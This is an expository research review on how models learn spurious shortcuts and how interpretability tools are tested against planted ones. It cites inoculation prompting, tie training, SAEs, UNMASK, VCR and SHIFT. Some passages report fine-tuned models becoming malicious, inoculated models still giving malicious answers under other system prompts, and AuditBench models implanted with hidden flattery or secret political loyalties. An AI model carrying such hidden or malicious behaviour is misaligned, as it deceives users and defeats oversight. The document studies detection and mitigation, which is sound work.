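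This seems to contradict the results on naming the intended feature, because a trainer who wants capitals and names them in the training prompt gets a model that writes in Spanish. The two cases differ in whether the instruction stays after training. A classifier's instruction is part of the question it answers, so it would normally stay in the prompt, where the model can keep following it. An inoculation prompt is removed after training, so the model keeps only what it had to learn beyond that prompt. A trainer who names the intended feature during training and then drops the instruction could therefore strengthen the shortcut.

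### Inoculating against a cue in restaurant reviews

The second team's paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to a classifier. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all other reviews scored 0, 1 or 2. The model could therefore use the mention of ambiance to tell which end of the scale a review belonged to, but it still had to read the sentiment to get the exact score. The test data reversed the correlation.

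The inoculation prompts stated that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher sentiment. The best of the six recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost when trained on the correlated data. Prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

The researchers could largely predict before training which prompts would work. They gave each prompt to the original model and measured how much more accurate it was on reviews that fitted the training correlation than on reviews that reversed it. This gap, which indicates how much the prompt makes the model rely on the shortcut, had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after inoculation. In three other tasks, the equivalent correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69. The test failed for a base model that did not follow instructions,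 because none of the prompts brought out the unwanted behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for this relationship. Let *T*\* be the level of a trait that the training data reward, *T*ₛ the level that the inoculation prompt produces in the original model, and *k* the share of the training effect that carries over once the prompt is gone. Then

change in the trait without the prompt = *k*(*T*\* − *T*ₛ)

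If the data reward a trait at 80 on a scale of 100 and *k* = 1, the formula predicts a change of 5 for a prompt that already produces a level of 75, and a change of 70 for one that produces 10. It also predicts that a prompt can suppress a wanted trait if it also produces that trait. This happened when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playful replies also made the original model more empathetic, and the inoculated model learned little of either trait. Inoculating against brevity, however, left playfulness almost intact. Inoculation is therefore least useful when the shortcut and the intended feature are hard to produce separately.

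An inoculated model may also keep the unwanted behaviour and show it only in some contexts. Fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, and telling it during training that it is "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduces this. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated this way still gave malicious answers under various other system prompts, including a benign one. An experimenter who tests the held-out cells with only one prompt can miss this kind of reliance.

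*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) attributes part of the method's effect to training with any fixed prompt, because a model can tie what it learns to that prompt. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next weakens this tie and brings back more of both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour at test time. The poor results with food and shoe size suggest that a fixed prompt is only part of the explanation.

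### Making the weaker feature more intense

A trainer can also make the losing feature more obvious in the text without changing the prompt. The feature-strength researchers could do this for 33 of their 37 features. Some features, such as writing in all capitals, can't be made stronger. To strengthen lying, they made every sentence outrageously false. In one passage, ocean tides come from clockwork engines that "Emperor Neptune VII" installed under the Atlantic in 1812.

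Even then, emotional tone still beat lying. In one example, a classifier favored the label "emotional" by 10.4 nats for a truthful but emotional passage, and "not emotional" by 5.6 nats for the unemotional passage about tides. These average to a margin of 8 nats for emotional tone over lying.

Across all the pairs, intensity affected fine-tuned models far more than probes:

| | Fine-tuning | Probing |
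|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the intensified feature | 3.7 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Changes of winner | 58% of near ties | 1 of 663 contests |

The fine-tuning average covers the 380 pairs in which the researchers could vary the intensity. The shift was 2.2 nats for pairs with a large gap in strength, 4.4 for a medium gap and 6.7 for near ties. More intense examples therefore shift the result most where the outcome was already uncertain, and do not overturn margins of 10 to 30 nats.

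The small effect on probes suggests that a dramatic lie moves the average activations only slightly further than a subtle one. Weak features also start so low that even a large increase can leave them weaker than a competing feature. Under the earlier approximation, a feature's strength is half the squared length of its activation footprint. Doubling that length from 1 to 2 raises the strength from 0.5 to 2, still well below the 4.5 of a feature with a footprint of length 3.

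### Safety features in a larger model

A larger model might recognise lies or harmful advice that a model with 1.7 billion parameters misses. To check this, the researchers repeated the contests involving safety features on Qwen3.6-27B, using the same passages and training procedure. Under fine-tuning, all the safety features were stronger than in the smaller model, but the gain was large only for harmful advice, and lying and sycophancy remained relatively weak. Naming the intended feature worked well for all of them, including lying. The effects on probes were again weaker.

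Qwen3.6-27B is also from a newer generation than Qwen3-1.7B, so size may not explain all of the gain. Still, the result suggests that a feature can lose in a small model partly because the model is poor at detecting it, and that the instruction helps more when the model can already do what the instruction requires.

### Counterexamples and a third cell

The most direct remedy is to add examples that break the correlation. A trainer who wants the model to use the code rule can add some Spanish prose labelled Y and some English code labelled X. In the feature-strength experiments, the effect of these counterexamples depended on how many there were, not on their share of the training set. For example, if 50 were enough in a set of 1,000, about 50 would also be enough in a set of 10,000. Lovering and colleagues reported the share of shortcut-only examples that models needed, but the training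 set in their number task always had 200,000 examples, so the share and the count rose together.

For fine-tuning, a likely reason is that an example's training signal fades as the model learns it, which also causes gradient starvation. A counterexample that the model gets wrong by 5 nats produces a signal about 150 times as strong as a confounded passage that it gets right by 5 nats.

The result is harder to explain for probes. If a probe pointed exactly along the difference between the class means, the share would matter. Suppose that a fraction *f* of each class consists of counterexamples, and that the footprints of language and code are perpendicular, with lengths |*u*| = 3 and |*v*| = 2. The difference between the class means is then (1 − 2*f*)*u* + *v*, and Spanish prose scores

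½[(1 − 2*f*)|*u*|² − |*v*|²] = ½[9(1 − 2*f*) − 4]

The simple geometry predicts which feature a probe follows in fully confounded data, but it seems to predict poorly once the data contain exceptions. It implies that the probe switches from language to code when *f* passes about 28%, however many passages there are, but real probes did not behave this way.

Sometimes a trainer can obtain only one of the two missing combinations. The researchers simulated this by adding the whole of one held-out cell, labelled according to the weaker feature, and testing on the other. Adding Spanish prose labelled Y rules out the language rule but leaves two others:

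| Passage | Correct label | Code rule | Language rule | Spanish-and-code rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code (in training) | X | X | X | X |
| English prose (in training) | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose (added) | Y | Y | X | Y |
| English code (held out) | X | X | Y | Y |

Adding examples from the third cell moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature. The classifier then labelled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures occurred when the intended feature was a safety behaviour such as lying. A failure is hard to interpret because a classifier that gets English code wrong (see table) may still be sorting by language and making errors on the added passages, or it may have learned to answer X only for Spanish code.

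The effect of the third cell also depended on the competing feature. It helped against almost every one, but made hardly any difference against a feature that transforms the whole text, such as leetspeak. Developers who build a lie detector from flawed data should therefore not assume that one kind of counterexample will be enough.

### Tie training

A chatbot trained on preferences between replies can learn to use length as a shortcut if the accurate replies that people prefer are also longer. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, ICML, 2026) analyses how this happens in DPO and proposes a remedy called tie training.

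In their simplified model, a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the margin *m* is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's. Training reduces the loss ln(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), which falls as the margin grows. A spurious feature such as length can gain weight in two ways:

- **Mean bias.** If preferred replies are longer on average, the first training step already gives length some weight.
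- **Leakage.** Even if neither reply is longer on average, the difference in length may vary with the difference in accuracy. Some of the weight that belongs to accuracy then shifts to length.

Both depend on the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove either one. The proof assumes that margins stay small and that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features.

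Tie training adds pairs of equally good replies that differ in their spurious features, and labels one reply in each pair "preferred" at random. Suppose a model favours the longer reply in a pair by 2 nats. If the longer reply is labelled "preferred", training raises the weight on length by an amount proportional to 0.12, and if the shorter reply is, training lowers the weight by an amount proportional to 0.88. On average, the weight falls until the model favours neither reply. Both replies are equally accurate, so the tie doesn't change the weight on accuracy.

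In the simplest version of the theory, the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and λ and σ² measure how much the spurious features vary within ordinary pairs and within ties. With 25% ties and σ² = 5λ, the fraction is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or about 38%. The formula depends on the share of ties, but in the feature-strength experiments only the number of counterexamples mattered. The assumption of small margins may explain the difference. When margins are small, every ordinary pair keeps changing the weights, but a fine-tuned classifier with margins of 10 nats has almost stopped learning from the examples it gets right.

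Moya and colleagues first tested the method on linear models, where the spurious weights shrank as the formula predicts. They then tested it on a small neural network with artificial data. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. With 25% ties, its accuracy rose to about 70%.

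Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and other irrelevant details correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. The ties made up 30% of the training data in the last two rows:

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
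|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The middle row shows that extra training data cannot explain the whole improvement, since both kinds of tie added the same amount of data. But the scores also reflect factors other than reliance. A model that still favoured the irrelevant details should do worse when the correlation is reversed than when it is absent, yet the model in the last row did better. The test sets may differ in difficulty, or the model may have learned to disfavour some of the details slightly.

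A model learns nothing from a tie if it already has no preference between the two replies. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs, found the ties where it most strongly preferred one reply, and retrained it from the start with those ties added. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. The gain was smaller in a task where the safer reply usually contained more emojis, with accuracies of 68.4% for selected ties and 59.3% for random ones.

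*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces the random labels with ones that always go against the shortcut, weighted to cancel the mean bias exactly. This does not remove leakage, and the trainer must know which way the shortcut points. Random labels don't require that knowledge, and in principle they reduce reliance on any spurious feature that differs within the tied pairs, even one nobody has thought of. In the language-model experiments, however, the researchers knew the spurious features and built the ties around them. Nobody has yet shown that training on randomly labeled ties works on natural preference data, where someone also has to judge whether two replies are equally good.

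### Probes and fine-tuned models as instruments

A passage probe mostly measures the model as it was before training. Instructions and more vivid examples barely change its result, so it is a repeatable way to compare how prominent different features are in a model's activations. For the same reason, it is a poor choice for someone who has only confounded data and wants a classifier for the weaker feature. They would probably do better to fine-tune the model and name the feature in the prompt. A probe at the answer token might respond more to the instruction, because the model combines the instruction with the passage there.

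The feature a fine-tuned model relies on depends on the prompt, the examples and the model's size. A claim that a model "prefers language to code" is therefore incomplete without the prompt used, and researchers comparing two models should use the same prompt for both.

This sensitivity is also useful for testing interpretability tools. When two features are close in strength, an experimenter may be able to train two classifiers on identical passages and labels, changing only the feature that the prompt names, so that one sorts by language and the other by code. A tool that analyzes only the training passages would give the same answer for both, so it would be wrong about at least one.

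## Testing whether interpretability tools find a planted shortcut

In a ground-truth test of an interpretability tool, the experimenter already knows the answer. The experimenter trains a classifier on Spanish code and English prose, then runs it on held-out Spanish prose and English code to check which feature it relies on. The person using the tool has to name that feature, but gets only the classifier and more passages like the training ones. With the held-out passages, anyone could find the feature by running the classifier on them, without using the tool. Withholding them imitates cases like the hospital X-rays, where nobody can get the examples that would settle the question.

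Researchers can also get ground truth by building a network by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which researchers compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, so they know every step of the computation. Such networks may have little in common with trained ones. With a planted shortcut, the tester can study an ordinary trained model, but knows only which feature the model relies on, not how it computes the answer.

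The check on the held-out cells is essential, because planting a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model acquires it. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models, each implanted with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. When *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, only seven passed a check fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Without the check, a tool that found nothing in the other six might have looked worse than it was.

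A tester can ask three things of a tool:

| Question | Model | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Can it confirm a suspected shortcut? | Relies on the shortcut | Which shortcut to look for |
| Can it discover an unsuspected one? | Relies on the shortcut | Nothing about the shortcut |
| Does it stay silent when there is none? | Does not rely on the shortcut | Either |

In the last case, the shortcut should still be present in the inputs. A tool that flags every feature a model encodes would do well on the first two questions and badly on the third.

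A high score also has to be compared with a suitable baseline. With fine-tuned models, someone who always named the stronger feature could score above 90% without looking at the classifier. A tester can prevent this by making pairs of classifiers that have the same training passages but rely on opposite features. With ten such pairs, always naming the stronger feature gives 10 right answers out of 20, and random guessing has about a 2% chance of giving 15 or more.

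### Word-importance methods for text classifiers

An early test of this kind for language concerned salience methods, which score how important each token of a text was to a prediction. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used three kinds of shortcut:

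- **Single token.** One marker means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The markers determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both markers are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Adding examples with shortcuts enlarged each training set by 20%. Their labels followed the markers regardless of the text, so some negative reviews were labelled positive. The data therefore favoured the marker rule over the intended one, whereas both rules would fit a fully confounded set equally well. This makes the ground truth firmer, but it leaves less ambiguity about which rule the model should learn from the data.

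To confirm that the models relied on the markers, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the markers. Every model scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. They then measured each method's precision. For a two-token shortcut, this is the share of the method's two top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut.

The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the vector that represents a token. The result is another vector, which the user must reduce to a single score, for example by taking its length or the mean of its entries. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's vector. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME hides random sets of words, records the model's answers and fits a linear model to them.

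| Method | Precision on BERT | Precision on an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, with masked or unknown words as the blank input | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The ranges cover nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The length of the gradient, which some researchers had considered too crude, worked best for BERT, but taking the mean of the same gradient gave very poor results. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 for token-in-context shortcuts in long reviews. A method that works with one model and one kind of shortcut can therefore fail when either changes.

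These scores come from single training runs, and only from models that rely on the shortcut. They show whether a method can confirm a suspected shortcut, but not how often it would falsely report one.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a rarer and more natural shortcut. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training set, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the data. Swapping the "negative" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and swapping the "positive" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%. They found attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that responded to the name and pushed the prediction towards one label.

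They turned this finding into a salience method and tested it by comparing its scores for the planted name with its scores for random names in the same reviews. The random names control for false alarms, but only within a model that has a shortcut. The new method and LIME both separated the planted name from the random names better than integrated gradients did, and the new method needed one model run per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off the heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6.

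### Explanations and unknown shortcuts in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, investigated all three questions using image classifiers. These estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The planted shortcut was a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, always paired with one class.

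They used a "spurious score" to confirm that a model relied on the shortcut. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the model assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and measured the share that the model then assigned to the class paired with it. A model that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut.

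Four of the methods produce heat maps of the pixels that matter. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut, on a similarity scale where 1 is identical and unrelated images score near zero. For the hospital tag, the results were:

| Task | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
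| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model didn't, so a user would learn little from seeing it highlighted. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

To simulate an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on images without the tag. For bone age, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They regard values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from three of the four methods differed between the models. But a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag, and developers rarely have a sound model for comparison.

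They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to concepts the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, with fewer false alarms, but was less reliable for the blur. If the user's list did not include the shortcut, the results for the two models looked alike.

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew that the model might rely on a shortcut. The median ratings were:

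| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. Heat maps and TCAV helped unwarned participants a little, lowering their ratings by a point, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the model.

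In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a measure that works for every type of explanation and argued that some can detect unknown shortcuts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) extended the question to SAEs by comparing several ways of scoring which latents influence a language model's output. The methods agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but agreed poorly with what happened when the researchers ablated or amplified the latents. When the researchers edited sentences, the methods located an inserted sentiment well above chance (0.79, where 0.5 is chance) but were barely better than chance at locating a deletion (0.52). Several tools can therefore agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement can't replace ground truth.

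### Probes and sparse autoencoders on correlated data

A tool that learns from examples can itself pick up a shortcut. A probe for Spanish trained only on Spanish code and English prose may detect code instead. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how strongly two features must correlate before probes and SAEs confuse them.

They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has labels for four features:

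- voice (active or passive)
- tense (past or present)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The researchers then raised the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, by including more sentences that had both. They kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed, so the confound was in the tools' training data rather than the models'.

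For each feature, Mueller and colleagues found the latent whose activity correlated best with it, then averaged these correlations across features to score the tool. For probes, they used each probe's output in place of a latent. An ideal tool would score 1 no matter how strongly the features were correlated with each other in its training data.

Probes stayed stable up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then got worse, but they still beat the SAEs up to about 0.9. Probes are therefore the better choice for someone who already knows which feature to look for and has labels for it. One type of SAE, called an SSAE, held steady even at a correlation of 1. SSAEs train on the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences, which gives them information that single sentences do not contain. Mueller and colleagues note that without extra assumptions, no method can separate two features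 that always occur together.

The SAEs also did well on other correlational measures. Most latents responded to only one feature, and simple classifiers could recover every feature from the latents almost perfectly. The main weakness was that the SAEs spread each feature over many latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

These scores suggest that changing the best latent for science should make the text more scientific and leave its tense and sentiment alone. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs. They set it to five times its highest value in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every feature changed. The selectivity of a latent is

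selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the other features|

The sum covers every value of the other features. For science, these are two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. If each of the seven changed half as much as science did, selectivity would be 1/3.5, or 0.29. The measured averages, with the best latent in brackets, were:

| Type of SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
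|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU (standard) | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K (keeps only the most active latents) | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K (keeps only the most active latents) | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

In every row, the combined side effects were larger on average than the intended effect. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently worsen selectivity, so the correlated training data cannot be the main cause of the poor selectivity.

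Interactions between latents do not explain the side effects either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. Each latent affects several features by itself. This may be because the latents that detect a feature in the input differ from those that control it in the output, as other researchers had found.

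Suppose an investigator testing a confounded classifier finds the latent that best tracks Spanish, suppresses it and sees the classifier's answer change from X to Y. If suppressing the latent also changes how the model represents code, the classifier may have been relying on code rather than Spanish. This setting is simple, with artificial sentences and only four features, and an unusually large change to a latent may have more side effects than a small one. But a tool that cannot isolate a feature here is unlikely to do so in ordinary text, where far more features overlap.

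### UNMASK: proposing shortcuts and editing them out

UNMASK, the system used to show that BERT relied on nine of ten correlated patterns in MNLI, addresses discovery more directly. Ravuru and Srivastava give a language model training examples without their labels and ask it for surface patterns that the task does not logically require. The model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so the system can run it on the whole dataset.

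It then narrows down the candidates:

1. It keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
2. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one, and checks whether the classifier still favours the associated label.
3. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of real examples. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model confirms that the meaning relevant to the label is unchanged.
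4. It keeps the pattern only if the edits significantly lower the probability of the associated label.

In one MNLI pattern, the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". Its odds ratio was 10.01, compared with 2.86 for "never" alone, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. A search based only on correlations would have ranked it highly.

Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier studies had established which patterns each model uses. This gave them weaker ground truth than if they had planted the shortcuts themselves. To check for false alarms, they used two collections of film reviews. UNMASK tested five correlated patterns in one and eight in the other, and the edits lowered the associated label's probability by less than one percentage point on average. This is the right result, because a sentiment classifier should use words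 of praise, but it comes from one training run of one model.

On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK found ten patterns without access to demographic labels. Together they covered six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". The ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain BERT's last layer on balanced data. This raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and identity group where the classifier does worst) from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using human-labelled groups.

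UNMASK would have difficulty with Spanish code and English prose because its second step needs examples where the pattern and the label disagree, and a fully confounded set has none. Its patterns must also be short programs, which rules out most features of style or topic, though a program could probably recognise Spanish. UNMASK finds shortcuts by creating the missing examples. Editing the Spanish out of Spanish code, for instance, would produce English code, one of the held-out cells. The method is therefore most useful where a language model can write such examples and someone can trust the edits. In an audit of 100 edited examples, 94 kept their original label.

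### Visual concept ranking

Visual concept ranking (VCR) instead uses the model's internal activations. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method for models that take both images and text. A separate model first scores how well each of thousands of words describes each image. For each word, VCR finds a direction in the target model's activations that tracks that word's scores. It then calculates how much a small step in that direction would change the probability of a given answer.

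To test the scores, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B to label simple drawings "positive" or "negative". They used eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. Each training set had 400 images. The correlation between one feature in a pair and the positive label was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the other feature had the opposite correlation. At −1 and 1, either feature perfectly predicted the label.

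The test set had 200 images, with 50 for each combination of the two features being present or absent. The true effect of a feature was the average probability of "positive" on images with the feature minus the average on images without it. The other feature was equally common in both groups, so it could not distort this difference.

VCR's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the true effects across 800 combinations of feature, correlation and training run. For six of the eight pairs, the correlation was above 0.6. VCR failed on the other two, which concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom). Heat maps are better suited to those pairs because they show which parts of an image a model relies on.

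In two of the six successful pairs, the words the researchers had planned to use were not significant, so they looked at the top-ranked words and replaced "empty" and "filled" with "loops" and "spots", and "striped" and "solid" with "bars" and "cube". The method had found something relevant in both cases, but a user who asked only about "striped" would have wrongly concluded that stripes did not matter.

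A simpler method, which correlates the word scores with the model's answers and ignores its activations, did slightly better in this first test but failed when the audit images had different correlations from the training images. Janizek and colleagues trained models on data where feature A always accompanied the positive label and feature B usually accompanied the negative one. In the audit images, B usually accompanied the positive label instead. VCR gave B a negative score in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for the simpler method.

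They counted a negative score as correct because B correlated with the label in training. But A alone predicted every training label, so a model could have ignored B, and the right score would then be close to zero. A stricter test would compare each score with B's measured effect on the same model.

VCR also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. When OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct judged whether skin lesions were malignant, "tattoo" and "purpura" (a purple rash) ranked among the most important concepts. Janizek and colleagues had to work out from the images that best matched these words that they referred to purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. To test whether the ink affected the model's predictions, they added purple dots to pictures of healthy skin. On darker skin, the dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy whether or not the prompt included worked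 examples. On lighter skin, they did so only without the examples, as VCR had indicated.

### What passing certifies

A tool that passes has correctly identified what certain models rely on, for certain kinds of shortcut, but its account of how the model computes the answer may still be wrong. To test whether the tool helps users discover a shortcut, the tester must let them name any feature. Asking them to choose between language and code only tests whether it helps them confirm one, however well the tester hides the answer.

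The way a shortcut is planted can also make a test too easy. According to *AuditBench*, an automated investigator found hidden behaviours more easily in models trained on documents describing the behaviour than in models trained on demonstrations of it. The investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. A tool that examines a model's internals should therefore have to outperform competent prompting as well as chance.

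Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared planted behaviours with ones that arise naturally. They collected odd answers that language models gave to real users' prompts, edited the prompts, and measured which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function that generates random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

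An AI investigator then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It always had the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. All three kinds of tool had helped investigators find planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here, for either of the two main target models or with any of the three investigators.

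Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours leave an unusual trace. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may be active inside the model even when the conversation never mentions it, so an investigator can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation. In the natural cases, where the behaviour wasn't planted, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but one description-writing tool explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

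Confounded classifiers should be less vulnerable to this problem than models with hidden behaviours. Spanish and code both appear in every passage labelled X, so neither stands out, and the tool has to show which one the classifier relies on. The artificial markers that Bastings and colleagues used are easier to spot because they never occur in ordinary text.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a tool cannot identify a shortcut that the experimenter chose, in a model small enough to retrain as needed, a developer has little reason to trust the tool in cases where nobody can check its answer.

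## Removing a shortcut without examples that break the correlation

After an interpretability tool identifies a shortcut, the trainer still has to remove it. Without counterexamples, the trainer needs a classifier that follows the intended feature but has only the confounded passages to work with. The trainer might name that feature in the prompt, or decide which parts of the model's activations represent the shortcut and switch them off.

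### How a sparse autoencoder divides up activations

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break activations into parts that a person can recognise. An SAE rewrites an activation vector *x* as a weighted sum of fixed directions, plus a constant and an error:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + ε

Each latent has its own direction *v*ᵢ of length 1. The number *f*ᵢ, which is never negative, measures how active the latent is on the current text. The vector *b* is the same for every text, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. In the standard design, training minimises

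|ε|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so only a few latents are active on any one text. No labels specify which features the SAE should learn, but many latents respond to something recognisable, such as female pronouns.

Ablating latent *i* means setting *f*ᵢ to zero, which subtracts *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ from the activations and leaves the rest unchanged, including the error. The score of a linear probe with weights *w* on those activations falls by *f*ᵢ(*w* · *v*ᵢ). Suppose a latent has an activity of 4 on Spanish text and 0 on English text, and *w* · *v*ᵢ = 0.5. Ablating it lowers the log-odds of X by 2 nats on Spanish text and changes nothing on English text. Ablating enough latents of this kind leaves the probe with little information about language.

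### SHIFT on professors and nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned this idea into a method called SHIFT. To test it, they trained linear probes on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to classify people's professions from their biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender was a shortcut for profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

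SHIFT has four steps:

1. **Find the influential latents.** For each latent, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if they set the latent to zero. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they multiplied the slope of the loss by the distance to zero, averaging the slope over ten points along the way. This gave 67 influential latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
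2. **Judge them.** The researchers looked at the texts from a general collection that activated each latent most, and at the words the latent promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession. Some, for instance, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. **Ablate the irrelevant ones.**
4. **Retrain the probe, if necessary.** The new probe learns from the same confounded biographies but reads the activations of the ablated model.

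| Accuracy on profession (worst group) | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% (24.4%) | 67.7% (18.2%) |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8% (24.4%) | 67.3% (18.0%) |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% (76.0%) | 76.0% (50.0%) |
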